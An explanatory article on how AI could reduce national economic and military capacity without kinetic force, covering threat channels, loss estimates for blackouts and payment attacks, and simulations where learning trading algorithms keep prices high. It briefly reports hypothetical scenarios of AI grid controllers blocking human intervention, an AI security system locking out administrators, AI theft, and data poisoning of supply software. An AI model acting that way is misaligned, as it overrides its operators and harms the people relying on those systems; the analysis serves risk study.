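# Non-kinetic ways AI could weaken economies and armed forces

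## What the claim says and what would support it

Non-kinetic AI threats are ways artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce a country's economic output or military strength without bombs, missiles or troops. Someone might use AI to manipulate a financial market or shut down a power grid. An AI system might also fail after banks or armies come to rely on it, or mislead officials who take its advice. Governments and researchers have warned of such harms for years, mostly by describing what could happen. Showing that AI has already caused such harm requires evidence that the harm occurred and would not have occurred without AI.

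### History of the idea

The idea predates the AI systems now associated with it. In February 1999 Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, two colonels in the Chinese air force, published *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book on how new technology was making military and civilian means harder to tell apart. According to the summary translation in U.S. Embassy Beijing's *PLA Colonels on "Unrestricted Warfare"* (1999), they counted a deliberate stock market crash, a computer virus and an unstable exchange rate among the new weapons. They also concluded that the conventional definition of war could not settle whether methods or effects make something an act of war.

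In a briefing note, ACD (2013), an American advocacy group, compared financial markets to a power grid and argued from two accidents. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes. On 1 August 2012, a technical breakdown at the trading firm Knight Capital disrupted trade in about 140 stocks and cost the firm over $400 million. The group reasoned that an adversary might cause such disruption deliberately. The accidents show that markets can be disrupted suddenly, but the argument leaves out that an attacker would also have to choose the moment and keep prices down afterwards.

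*Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, published by the Center for a New American Security in July 2018, warned that opponents could use AI to manipulate markets or destabilise currencies. The warning takes up a few sentences at the end of a passage about catching money launderers.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US federal commission, then gave the wider idea official standing. Its *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* (2021) described adversaries who stay below the threshold of direct military confrontation and use cyberattacks, espionage, political warfare and financial instruments. The commission acknowledged that widespread cyberattacks don't require AI, but claimed that AI had started to change them "in kind and in degree", with new threats to the economy and critical infrastructure. In a footnote, it compared this to counter-value targeting,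 Cold War strategists' term for aiming at an opponent's cities and economy.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) again include attacks on power and water, but give more weight to dependence on AI. They argue that access to advanced AI chips may come to determine a nation's economic power, and that economies and armed forces may grow so reliant on AI that no one can switch it off without risking collapse. They also expect rival states to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects, through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Only the cyberattacks would be non-kinetic. The paper is a work of strategy, and much of its reasoning starts from capabilities they expected AI to gain.

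### What counts as non-kinetic

American officials do not use "non-kinetic" consistently. US Air Force doctrine, quoted in Salas (2017), *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects*, classifies actions by their means. Kinetic actions use the force and energy of moving bodies, or directed energy such as a laser. All other actions are nonkinetic, and either kind may kill. The U.S. Department of Defense's reference entry *Non-Kinetic Means* instead classes directed energy as non-kinetic, along with hacking and chemical and biological agents. In joint doctrine, which covers all the US services, "lethal" and "nonlethal" have replaced both terms.

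For AI, the useful definition of non-kinetic harm is fairly narrow and based on the means used. It covers harm done through software, data, prices, supply or decisions, not through weapons that strike physically. It therefore excludes lasers, nerve agents and pathogens, even if AI helps design them.

A cyberattack that breaks machinery counts as non-kinetic here. The standard example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's nuclear facilities without any weapon striking them. Salas would probably leave Stuxnet out, because in her article she limits "nonkinetic" to effects that destroy nothing physically. The problem with her limit is that whether an operation counts then depends on how it turns out. *Differentiating Kinetic and Cyber Weapons to Improve Integrated Combat* (Dykstra, Inglis and Walcott, 2020) explains that cyber effects range from fully reversible to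 permanent, and that small, unnoticed changes in the target's software can alter them, so the same intrusion might halt a pump for an hour or wreck it.

The legal term "attack" cannot mark out the subject, because it can include some non-kinetic harms, such as the damage to the centrifuges, but not others, such as a run on a currency. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects governments' views on when a cyber operation counts as an attack under the laws of war. It is widely accepted that an operation likely to injure people or damage objects qualifies, even if the means are not violent. Governments disagree about operations that only stop something from working. Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage, while France, Germany and Japan, among others, hold that disabling the target can be enough. Israel's 2020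 statement adds that the law has never treated economic sanctions as attacks.

### Economic and military capacity

Economic capacity is what a country can produce and finance. Military capacity is the forces it can ready, move, supply and command. Together they make up national capacity, and they correspond roughly to parts of a framework that RAND, an American research organisation, drew up for the US Army in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000). The framework starts with national resources such as technology, skilled people and capital, then covers how well a state turns them into usable power, and ends with military capability.

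The framework goes beyond counts of steel and tanks because the Soviet Union and Iraq had been significant powers by most aggregate indicators, yet the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq's capabilities proved useless in war. It covers budgets, manpower, the defence industry and stocks of weapons, and also the training, doctrine and organisation that convert them into an ability to fight. This broader scope matters because non-kinetic harm can ground an air fleet without damaging any aircraft, for example by stopping fuel deliveries, and an inventory would show no loss.

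Falling share prices can overstate the damage to an economy. Owners lose wealth on paper, but the factories and workers are still there. Economic capacity drops only if the fall then reduces lending, investment or production, or raises the government's borrowing costs.

### Four channels

A channel is a way an AI system could reduce the capacity of an economy or armed force. The four channels are markets, infrastructure, dependence and corrupted decisions. The examples that follow are invented and deliberately simple.

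In the market channel, a hostile group could use AI to spread convincing false reports about a country's largest banks while selling the country's currency. This could frighten lenders and force the government to pay more to borrow.

In the infrastructure channel, an intruder might use AI to break into the computers that run a water treatment plant and leave a city without drinking water for a week. These computers are operational technology, meaning they control physical equipment such as pumps, power stations and refrigerators. Hendrycks and colleagues consider infrastructure an easy target because flaws in its software often go unfixed for years. Some systems cannot stop for an update, and others run software whose maker has gone out of business. The intruder may also have gained hidden access to the network in peacetime in order to disrupt it later, which is called pre-positioning.

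Dependence on AI can harm a country without any intrusion into its systems. If a foreign company withdrew the AI model that a country's customs offices use to clear cargo, goods would pile up in the ports. A fault in the model would have the same result. The model is a shared dependency, meaning a supplier, product or model that many organisations use and whose failure disrupts them all at once.

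Corrupted decisions are harder to notice. An enemy could alter the records that an army's supply software learns from, so that the software sends spare parts to the wrong bases. Officers might go along with it because it has usually been right. Tampering with an AI model's training data so that the model later misbehaves is called data poisoning. The officers' mistake would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in 2021 that even small manipulations of data could change how AI systems operate, and cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their AI systems.

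### Three origins of harm

Harm through any of these channels can start with a hostile state or group using AI, an unintended malfunction or shared failure, or an AI agent acting outside its instructions. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar list: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI. Rival states and rogue actors both use AI on purpose, so for tracing harm they belong together as hostile use. The list has no category for malfunction, although a bad update to a widely used model could stop as many businesses as an attack. They also place ChaosGPT, an agent that tried to cause harm but accomplished nothing, under loss of control. It fits better under hostile use because it was following its user's instructions.

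What a scenario has to explain depends on how the harm starts. For hostile use, it has to identify a person or government with a reason to act. A malfunction requires no motive, and what matters most is how many organisations share the faulty part. If an agent acts outside its instructions, the scenario has to explain what access its operators gave it and how soon they would notice. The precautions also differ. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, and a search for faults would find nothing wrong with such a system.

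### The questions a scenario must pass

Sienicki and Sienicki write about human extinction, a far more extreme outcome than a damaged economy, but their method carries over. They break each scenario into steps and ask for separate evidence at every one, since support for one step does not automatically extend to the rest. For lost economic or military capacity, five questions cover the ground:

1. Can AI do it?
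2. Does someone have the access and the motive?
3. Did harm follow?
4. Was the harm national in scale, and did it last?
5. Would it have happened without AI?

An attacker needs access to both a capable model and the target. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, can refuse or monitor customers. They can't do this with users of an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can run it from its published parameters. Getting into the target often takes longer than getting a model. Dykstra and colleagues note that a missile gains access and has its effect almost at once, whereas cyber operators may spend weeks or months building access to one particular system. Motive is harder to judge from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers who expect to remain anonymous will be more willing to strike. However, a state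 that trades heavily with its target has a reason to hold back, because it would bear part of the damage itself.

"Lasting" means different things for economies and armed forces. A day's lost production may be made up within the month and hardly show in annual output, but a headquarters that loses its communications for a few hours on the first day of a war may never make up the loss. Salas describes planners who need an enemy command post out of action at a set time but cannot bomb it because of what stands nearby. A network attack that silences the post for the right few hours would serve the operation as well as bombing it.

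Long scenarios deserve caution because each uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose that each of the first four steps has a 70 per cent chance, given that the steps before it have occurred. The chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. That figure applies to a single route, and other routes to the same harm would raise the total. Sienicki and Sienicki do not apply one such formula to every pathway, because a malfunction and an attack involve different steps.

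The fifth question concerns AI's added contribution, which is the part of a harm that would not have occurred, or not at that size or speed, without AI. If an attack costs a country $10 billion and the same attackers would have caused $8 billion of damage with older tools, AI added $2 billion. The comparison must also assume that the defenders lack AI. If AI helps them more than it helps the attackers, its added contribution is negative. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to have the advantage against infrastructure because repairs are slow. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence hoped AI would improve defences but did not think it could protect systems that are vulnerable by design.

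### Which evidence answers which question

| Kind of evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on simulated networks, experiments on AI models | Can AI do it? | Whether anyone could reach the real target, and what would follow |
| Incident reports | Did someone have access and motive? Did harm follow? | National scale, and often how much the AI mattered |
| Loss records | Did harm follow? How large was it, and how long did it last? | What would have happened without AI |
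| Economic models, simulated markets | How large could a loss be, with and without AI? | Whether the assumptions hold outside the model |
| Audits and war records | Did armed forces lose capacity, and for how long? | Whether AI would change the result |
| Exercises and expert judgement | Any of the five, where nothing firmer exists | Whether the experts are right |

Capability tests are the easiest evidence to overinterpret. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which machines found and exploited weaknesses in each other's software while repairing their own. The contest showed that automated attacks were possible on a network built for it, but the machines made little use of machine learning, as the Center for a New American Security pointed out. Researchers now run AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where attacks can't harm real systems.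 Success there also shows only capability, since a live target may have different software, alert staff or a manual override. Reports of real intrusions in which AI did much of the work also provide evidence of access and sometimes of motive.

In the summer of 2017, an attack on Ukrainian government systems, generally attributed to Russia, spread across Europe. According to Dykstra and colleagues, the malware, known as Petya, knocked out most of the shipping line Maersk's computer systems worldwide. The attackers did this without AI, so the case provides a baseline for what older tools could already do. It is also good evidence that harm can spread far beyond its target through shared systems, but it doesn't show that AI would have made the damage worse.

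Economists can at least model the same disruption with and without AI, provided they have prices for the losses. For power cuts, they use the value of lost load, the estimated economic cost of each unit of electricity demanded but not supplied. The result depends heavily on that figure and on how long the modeller assumes the power cut lasts.

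## How economists estimate the output lost to a disruption

A failure at one company or power station becomes a national loss in stages. It first stops work at the businesses it hits directly. Firms that buy from them then run out of parts, and firms that sell to them lose orders. If customers or banks can't make payments, businesses that could otherwise operate may also have to stop. Once the failure ends, businesses recover some of the lost production as factories work overtime and customers make purchases they had put off.

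### The basic formula

A simple calculation covers all of these stages:

Lost output = share of activity stopped × daily output × days × part not recovered

Daily output is what the affected economy normally produces in a day, usually its annual gross domestic product (GDP) divided by 365. The share of activity stopped is the fraction of that output that ceases, including at firms that stop only because their suppliers or banks have failed. Days is the length of the stoppage. If service returns gradually, the modeller adds up partial days, so two days at half capacity count as one. The last term is the fraction of the lost output that nobody makes up, either by switching to another supplier during the stoppage or by producing more afterwards.

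Suppose a country produces $10 billion a day and a failure stops a fifth of its economy for five days. The activity that stops is worth 0.2 × $10 billion × 5, or $10 billion. If firms recover half of that output over the following months, the country has lost $5 billion.

The last term differs greatly between industries. A car plant that misses two shifts can often add two at the weekend, but a restaurant can't make up the lunches it didn't serve. The term also depends on how long the stoppage lasts, because overtime can make up for a lost day much more easily than for a lost quarter. The formula leaves out wrecked equipment and spoiled stock, which modellers have to add separately.

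### A blackout in the north-eastern United States

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, estimates the cost of an imagined cyberattack on the US power grid. After months of preparation, hired hackers use software to damage 50 of the nearly 700 generators that Lloyd's counts in the region. The attack takes place in July. Undamaged generators also shut down while engineers look for the cause, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. In the mildest of three versions, half the power is back within three days and the rest within two weeks. The estimated cost to the US economy is $243 billion in that version and over $1 trillion in the most extreme one.

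The basic formula gives a rough check on the mildest version. The blackout area produces 32 per cent of US GDP, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2015). US GDP was about $18 trillion in 2015, so the area produced roughly $15.8 billion a day. In a technical appendix, Lloyd's adds up the partial days and gets the equivalent of 3.78 days without power for the whole region. If all activity stopped with the power and businesses recovered none of the lost output later, the loss would be $15.8 billion × 3.78, or about $60 billion.

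The Cambridge researchers used a different method, based on the value of lost load. They multiplied the electricity each sector would go without by what a kilowatt-hour is worth to that sector. For a 48-hour power cut, they valued a kilowatt-hour at about $37 in wholesale and retail trade, $3 in manufacturing and $1.30 in mining. Multiplying out their figures for all 16 sectors gives a direct loss of about $61 billion. The missing electricity comes to 9.85 billion kilowatt-hours, so the average loss is about $6.20 per kilowatt-hour. This is very close to the formula's result, although about $7.5 billion of the direct loss falls on households, and GDP would not count most of that.

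These values come from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria. The researchers found no equally detailed breakdown for the United States and expected the differences between sectors to be similar there. They based the 9.85 TWh on average demand throughout the blackout. Assuming peak demand instead would raise it to 18.5 TWh and almost double the direct loss.

The US total of $243 billion is about four times the direct loss. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2016) cites a model from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics as the source of the wider costs. Models of this kind estimate how a shock affects spending, investment and trade, often for years after power is restored. Roughly three-quarters of the US total therefore depends on how the macroeconomic model treats the aftermath, which is much harder to check than the hours without power. The Cambridge team also found a large gap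 between two measures of loss when it studied an attack on Britain's electricity network. ITRC, a British infrastructure research group, puts the losses to sectors at £11.6 billion to £85.5 billion, and the overall GDP loss over the following five years at £49 billion to £442 billion.

Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable, but places it within the 1-in-200-year range of disasters that insurers must be able to survive. On the appendix's curve of historical power losses, a 1-in-200-year event cuts supply by 178 TWh. The most extreme version of the scenario cuts it by 68 TWh, even at peak demand. A power cut of that size is therefore believable, but the curve doesn't show how likely hackers are to cause one.

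### Why a cheap input can matter more than its price

Electricity customers in the blackout region pay $114.5 billion a year for 951 TWh, or about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each kilowatt-hour not supplied causes a loss of $6.20, about fifty times that price.

Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, would suggest a much smaller loss. When one industry in an efficient economy becomes slightly less productive, total output falls by the industry's loss of productivity multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. Electricity sales equal about 2 per cent of the blackout region's GDP, so if the power industry became 10 per cent less productive, the region would lose about 0.2 per cent of its output. Extending the rule to a complete blackout gives a loss of only 2 per cent, which can't be right when the region's offices, trains and shop tills have all stopped.

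The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed why Hulten's theorem, which uses an input's share of spending to estimate lost output, fails for large shocks. The theorem describes the effect of small changes, before firms run seriously short of anything. If firms can't easily replace an input, each remaining unit becomes more valuable as supply shrinks, so losses grow faster than the shortage. If good substitutes exist, the theorem can overstate the damage. An input's share of spending is therefore a poor guide to what a country would lose without it.

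This matters for dependence on AI because a model may cost little compared with the value of the work that relies on it. Losing a model that clears cargo would cause some delays if customs staff can still do the work by hand, but it could shut down the port if they have forgotten how or the office has let them go.

### Three months without 5 per cent of US electricity

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research estimated the cost of scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough for a cost estimate. In one, AI systems that manage power grids impose longer and longer blackouts to balance supply and demand, and eventually stop people from intervening.

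To price it, they assumed that between 5 and 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. The calculation for the United States at 5 per cent runs as follows:

1. Americans bought 3,874 TWh of electricity in 2023, so three months' supply is about 968 TWh.
2. Five per cent of that is about 48.4 TWh. The paper gives 48.24 TWh, or 48.24 million megawatt-hours.
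3. The paper values each missing megawatt-hour at between $10,000 and $15,000.
4. The loss is therefore between $482 billion and $724 billion.

The table shows how the estimate changes with the price and the length of the shortage. The lowest price, $6,200 per megawatt-hour, is the average from the Lloyd's blackout.

| Length of shortage | Electricity missing | At $6,200 | At $10,000 | At $15,000 |
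|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.7 TWh | $23 billion | $37 billion | $56 billion |
| One month | 16.1 TWh | $100 billion | $161 billion | $241 billion |
| Three months | 48.24 TWh | $299 billion | $482 billion | $724 billion |

The largest figure is more than thirty times the smallest, although the share of electricity missing is 5 per cent throughout.

The paper's prices are probably too high for a three-month shortage, because they come from estimates for power cuts of 8 to 16 hours. Dividing US GDP by electricity sales gives about $7,500 of output per megawatt-hour, so at a price of $10,000, each missing megawatt-hour would destroy more output than the average one helps to produce. That is possible in a sudden cut, which can ruin goods and stop work without warning. Over three months, utilities could warn customers and disconnect the least valuable uses first. The values in the Lloyd's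 appendix fall as a cut lengthens, for similar reasons. A lost kilowatt-hour costs retailers and wholesalers an average of $81 in a four-hour cut, but $37 in a 48-hour one. Some costs would rise with time instead, because backup generators run out of fuel and shops run out of stock.

Adding the European Union and the 15 per cent case, Stix and colleagues arrived at a range of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion, with a midpoint of $2.26 trillion. (The paper prints the lower figure as $0.82 billion, but its own numbers multiply to trillions.)

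Some estimates are looser than others. In one scenario, an AI security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and government offices across the United States. The estimates of its cost come from scaling up the damage from two hurricanes. Hurricane Maria caused damage worth 87 per cent of Puerto Rico's GDP in 2017, and the same share of US GDP is $25.4 trillion. Hurricane Sandy provides a lower bound of $1.28 trillion. The comparison with Maria is weak because much of a hurricane's cost comes from wrecked homes and power lines, which a computer lockout would not destroy.

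In another scenario, people manage to shut down a runaway network of automated companies, but the shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation. To estimate the cost, the researchers used the 15 per cent fall in world output during the first years of the Great Depression, which would be $16.7 trillion today. At the low end of the scale, they put a theft by an AI system at $3 billion, though theft transfers money and doesn't by itself reduce what a country produces. The paper's purpose was to rank scenarios by severity, and the researchers did not say how likely any of them was.

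### Attacks on banks and payments

A bank that can't send payments leaves other banks short of money, even if their own computers work. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) estimates how far the shortage could spread, using records of 2018 payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for large transfers between banks.

The researchers deleted every payment that one of the five most active banks sent on a given day, but left in place the payments it received. That bank therefore accumulated money, while all other banks kept paying as normal. The researchers counted a bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves were more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days, which is unusually low for that bank.

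On average, 6 per cent of banks became impaired. They included some of the largest and held 38 per cent of all bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), puts the share at 31 per cent. An impaired bank is not necessarily failing. The economists could not observe how much money each bank wanted to hold, and the Federal Reserve could lend to banks that ran short. It might have to lend a great deal in a longer attack, since the average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

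The researchers then let each bank react by stopping its payments for the rest of the day once the gap between its outgoing and incoming payments exceeded its largest gap of the year. The unsent payments averaged more than 2.5 times daily US GDP.

The model measures how widely a payment failure spreads, so its figure of two and a half times daily GDP is the value of missing payments, not lost output. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018, more than thirty times what the economy produced in a working day, because most of that money was moving between financial firms. Without the attacked bank's own missing payments, the figure falls to 0.75 times daily GDP, and most of those payments were transfers between banks. A transfer that arrives a day late may do the economy no harm, or it may leave a company unable to pay its staff. The model does not estimate these effects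 on production.

Lloyd's (2023) estimated the GDP that would be lost to an attack on a major international payment system. With the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, it modelled three levels of severity across 107 countries. World output over the following five years was $2.2 trillion lower in the mildest case and $16 trillion lower in the most extreme. The headline figure of $3.5 trillion is an average of the three cases, weighted by likelihood. Spread over five years, it comes to about 0.6 per cent of world GDP a year. The United States would bear the largest share, at $1.1 trillion.

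The $3.5 trillion is the loss if such an attack happens. Lloyd's put the probability over five years at 3.32 per cent for the mildest case, 0.50 per cent for the middle case and 0.12 per cent for the extreme case, or about 4 per cent in total. Multiplying the loss by that total gives an expected loss of about $140 billion. This figure depends as much on the probabilities as on the economic estimates, and there is little history from which to estimate the probability of such rare events.

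### One supplier for a hundred firms

Failures at individual firms tend to average out across an economy when they are independent, but not when they come from a shared supplier. For example, two economies might each have 100 firms, each with a 2 per cent chance of stopping work this year. In the first, each firm has its own supplier and the failures are independent. In the second, all 100 firms depend on one supplier, which has a 2 per cent chance of failing and stopping them all.

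| | Separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms stopped | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no firm stops | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more stop | About 1 in 29,000 | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 stop | Practically zero | 2% |

Average losses are the same in both economies, so a forecast that reported only expected losses would be identical for both. The economy with the shared supplier does better in most years but has disastrous losses in a few. Statisticians call this higher chance of extreme losses a fatter tail.

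The loss in the disastrous year is also larger than the count of firms suggests, because all 100 firms stop and no competitors are left to serve their customers. When only two of the 100 stop, the others can serve most of those customers, so the last term in the loss formula is small.

Eisenbach and colleagues simulated a disruption of this kind, using regulators' lists of which banks share a provider of data and systems management. When they stopped payments at all of one provider's clients, banks holding an average of 60 per cent of assets became impaired, a figure that appears to include the clients themselves. Something similar happened to users of AI in June 2026, when a US export order led one developer to disable two models worldwide. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*).

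Sharing a supplier can still be sensible. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a large provider may have better security than a small bank could afford. If the shared supplier in the example cut its risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the average loss would halve. But the chance of losing all 100 firms at once would still be 1 per cent, compared with practically zero when each firm had its own supplier.

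### Measured inputs, assumed inputs and AI

All of these estimates combine data about the economy with assumptions about the disruption.

| Estimate | Taken from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, US blackout | Regional electricity sales; survey of Austrian businesses | Generators damaged; time to restore power; 48-hour values for longer cuts |
| Stix and colleagues, grid failure | Annual electricity sales; value of lost load for 8–16 hours | Share of demand unmet; three-month duration; constant price |
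| Eisenbach and colleagues, bank attack | Payments and reserves in 2018 | A full day without outgoing payments; the threshold for impairment; no official help |
| Lloyd's, payments attack | GDP of 107 countries | Severity and probability of each case |

The data are mostly good, but they describe the economy on ordinary days. The assumptions matter more than the data because the estimated loss often rises in direct proportion to them. In the electricity calculation, doubling the assumed number of days without power doubles the estimated loss, and better data on electricity sales would not show how long an attacker could keep the power off. The bank model relies least on guesswork because it replays real payments, but its results are also the furthest from an estimate of lost output.

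None of the four estimates includes AI in its calculations. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, people carry out the attack. AI causes the grid failure that Stix and colleagues priced, but their estimate would be the same if a storm had caused the same shortage. These estimates can therefore show how large a loss might be, but not how much AI would add to it.

To estimate that contribution, a modeller would have to change at least one input to reflect AI's effects. AI might make an attack more likely to succeed, let attackers hit more targets at once, or slow the recovery. In the Lloyd's payments scenario, for example, doubling all three probabilities would raise the expected loss from $140 billion to $280 billion, so AI's contribution would be $140 billion. But if AI also helped engineers restore payments sooner, halving the damage from each attack, the expected loss would return to $140 billion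 and AI's net contribution would be zero.

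## Simulated markets with AI traders

Economists can also study AI's effect on markets directly, by building a market in software and letting learning algorithms trade in it. They calculate how rational competitors would behave in the same market, then measure how much the algorithms' behavior differs. In these simulations, algorithms have learned to increase their profits at others' expense. None of the simulations described here estimates the cost to a national economy.

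### How an algorithm learns to trade

The simplest experiments use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each state (what it can observe, such as the last price) and a column for each action, such as buying ten shares. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit from taking that action in that state, including profits in later rounds.

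In every round, the program observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is its profit. It then updates one cell of the table:

New estimate = (1 − learning rate) × old estimate + learning rate × (profit + discount factor × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate is the weight given to the latest experience. The discount factor makes later profits count for slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose the old estimate for buying ten shares is 100, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95. The program buys, earns 8 and reaches a state where the best action is estimated at 100. The new estimate for buying is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 95), or 100.3.

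The program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. It sometimes has to choose at random, or it would never learn about actions that looked bad at first. Researchers make random choices very common at the start and gradually phase them out.

### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

Research on AI traders builds on an experiment about ordinary pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs sell competing products. Each program could choose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. Each stored both prices from the previous round, which gave it 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells, one for each price in each state.

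The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A gain of zero means the sellers earned no more than ordinary competitors, and 100 per cent means they earned as much as a perfect cartel. With two sellers, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 with three and 56 with four.

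High prices don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To check this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The second program cut its price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to the old level, in most cases within five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the second program dropped to about 1.54 however large the first cut had been. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profits in more than 95 per cent of cases.

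Economists call this response punishment, although the program has learned only which price earns the most after a given pair of prices, not that a rival has cheated. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could respond to a price cut, the profit gain almost disappeared.

The programs learned slowly. With moderate settings, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy, and a real company would lose money on many of the random prices it tried along the way. Newer methods may remove much of this obstacle. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites a 2026 study by Frick in which a more modern type of algorithm reached high prices with far less training than Q-learning.

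### Why AI traders hold back

Traders with inside knowledge can gain by buying less than they would if they competed. Suppose an asset sells for $100, two traders know it will soon be worth $112, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1.

- If they compete, each buys four units. The price rises to $108 and each earns $16.
- If they hold back, each buys three units. The price rises to $106 and each earns $18.
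- If one buys four and the other three, the price is $107. The first earns $20 and the second $15.

Two traders can both do better by holding back, but each is tempted to buy more. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning programs would hold back without communicating or being told to cooperate.

In each round of the main experiments, two AI traders know the true value of a new asset. They trade alongside traders who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore the news but buy when the price is low and sell when it is high. A dealer called a market maker sets the price and takes the other side of any leftover orders. It tries to keep the price close to the true value without holding too much of the asset. Each AI trader sees the current true value and the previous round's price and true value, then chooses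 from 15 order sizes.

When there was little random trading, the last price showed how heavily the two programs had traded. They learned to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade heavily after a large one. This works like the punishment in the pricing experiment, except that the programs respond to the market price because they can't see each other's orders.

To confirm this, the researchers added an unexpected order from the random traders. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of an AI trader's usual order had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all made both programs trade more heavily in the next round, by about the same amount each time. When the researchers stopped the programs from seeing the last price, the profit gain fell to zero.

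The programs' profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, while a perfect cartel's would have been only about 13 per cent above it. The average profit gain, which is the share of that possible increase the programs achieved, was about 75 per cent.

With heavy random trading, the last price no longer showed what the other program had done, but both programs still held back. The cause was a flaw in how they learned. A large order can lose a lot of money if random orders move the price the wrong way. The program's estimate of the profit from large orders then becomes far too low, and because it stops placing them, the estimate is never corrected. After a lucky large order, the estimate is too high, but the program keeps placing large orders and the estimate falls to a realistic level. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Dou and colleagues call the result "artificial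 stupidity". When they forced one program to trade heavily for a round in this market, the other did not respond.

Both mechanisms made prices less accurate. In the invented example, holding back leaves the price at $106, further from the true value of $112 than the competitive price of $108. Both also reduced liquidity, which the researchers measured by how much of each random order the market maker had to absorb. The profit gain generally shrank as they added more AI traders, up to nine.

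The AI traders' profits came from other market participants. The table shows average profits and losses in the model's own units. The market maker roughly broke even in every case.

| Amount of random trading | Each of the two AI traders | Investors who ignore the news | Random traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +54 | −108 | About 0 |
| High | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Very high | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

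These gains and losses cancel out. The AI traders would have made most of the money without colluding, because they knew the asset's true value. In the first case, the 10 per cent increase from colluding accounts for only about 5 of the 54 units. Inaccurate prices could still harm an economy by directing investment to the wrong companies, but the model doesn't include companies that raise money or hire people.

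Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because the traders had no agreement and no intent. Calvano and colleagues would accept the word for the first mechanism but probably not for the second, since their definition requires a scheme of reward and punishment. The distinction could matter in court, but other investors lose money either way.

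A more serious problem is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to learn in each session. At one trade per second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of normal stock market hours. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train their algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones. However, rival funds would not normally train their algorithms against each other, as the programs did here. It is not yet known whether algorithms trained separately would also hold back when they met in a real market.

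### Do language models follow the crowd?

Large language models learn from human writing, including social media posts by excited investors, so they might learn to follow a crowd. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, tested this by repeating with language models a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals. Each participant received a private signal about whether an asset's value was likely to be high or low, and could see how the market had moved. Participants herded if they ignored their signal and followed the market.

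Four language models received the same instructions. They based 61 to 97 per cent of their decisions on their own signal, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They let other people's trades override their signal in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the market trend.

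The models sometimes relied too much on their own signal. Earlier trades can reveal what other people know, so following them is sometimes the best choice. When Hansen and Lee explained how to make the most profitable decision, the models gave more weight to other trades but still tended not to follow the crowd. They also made very few rational decisions when red stood for a probable high value and green for a low one, the opposite of the usual convention.

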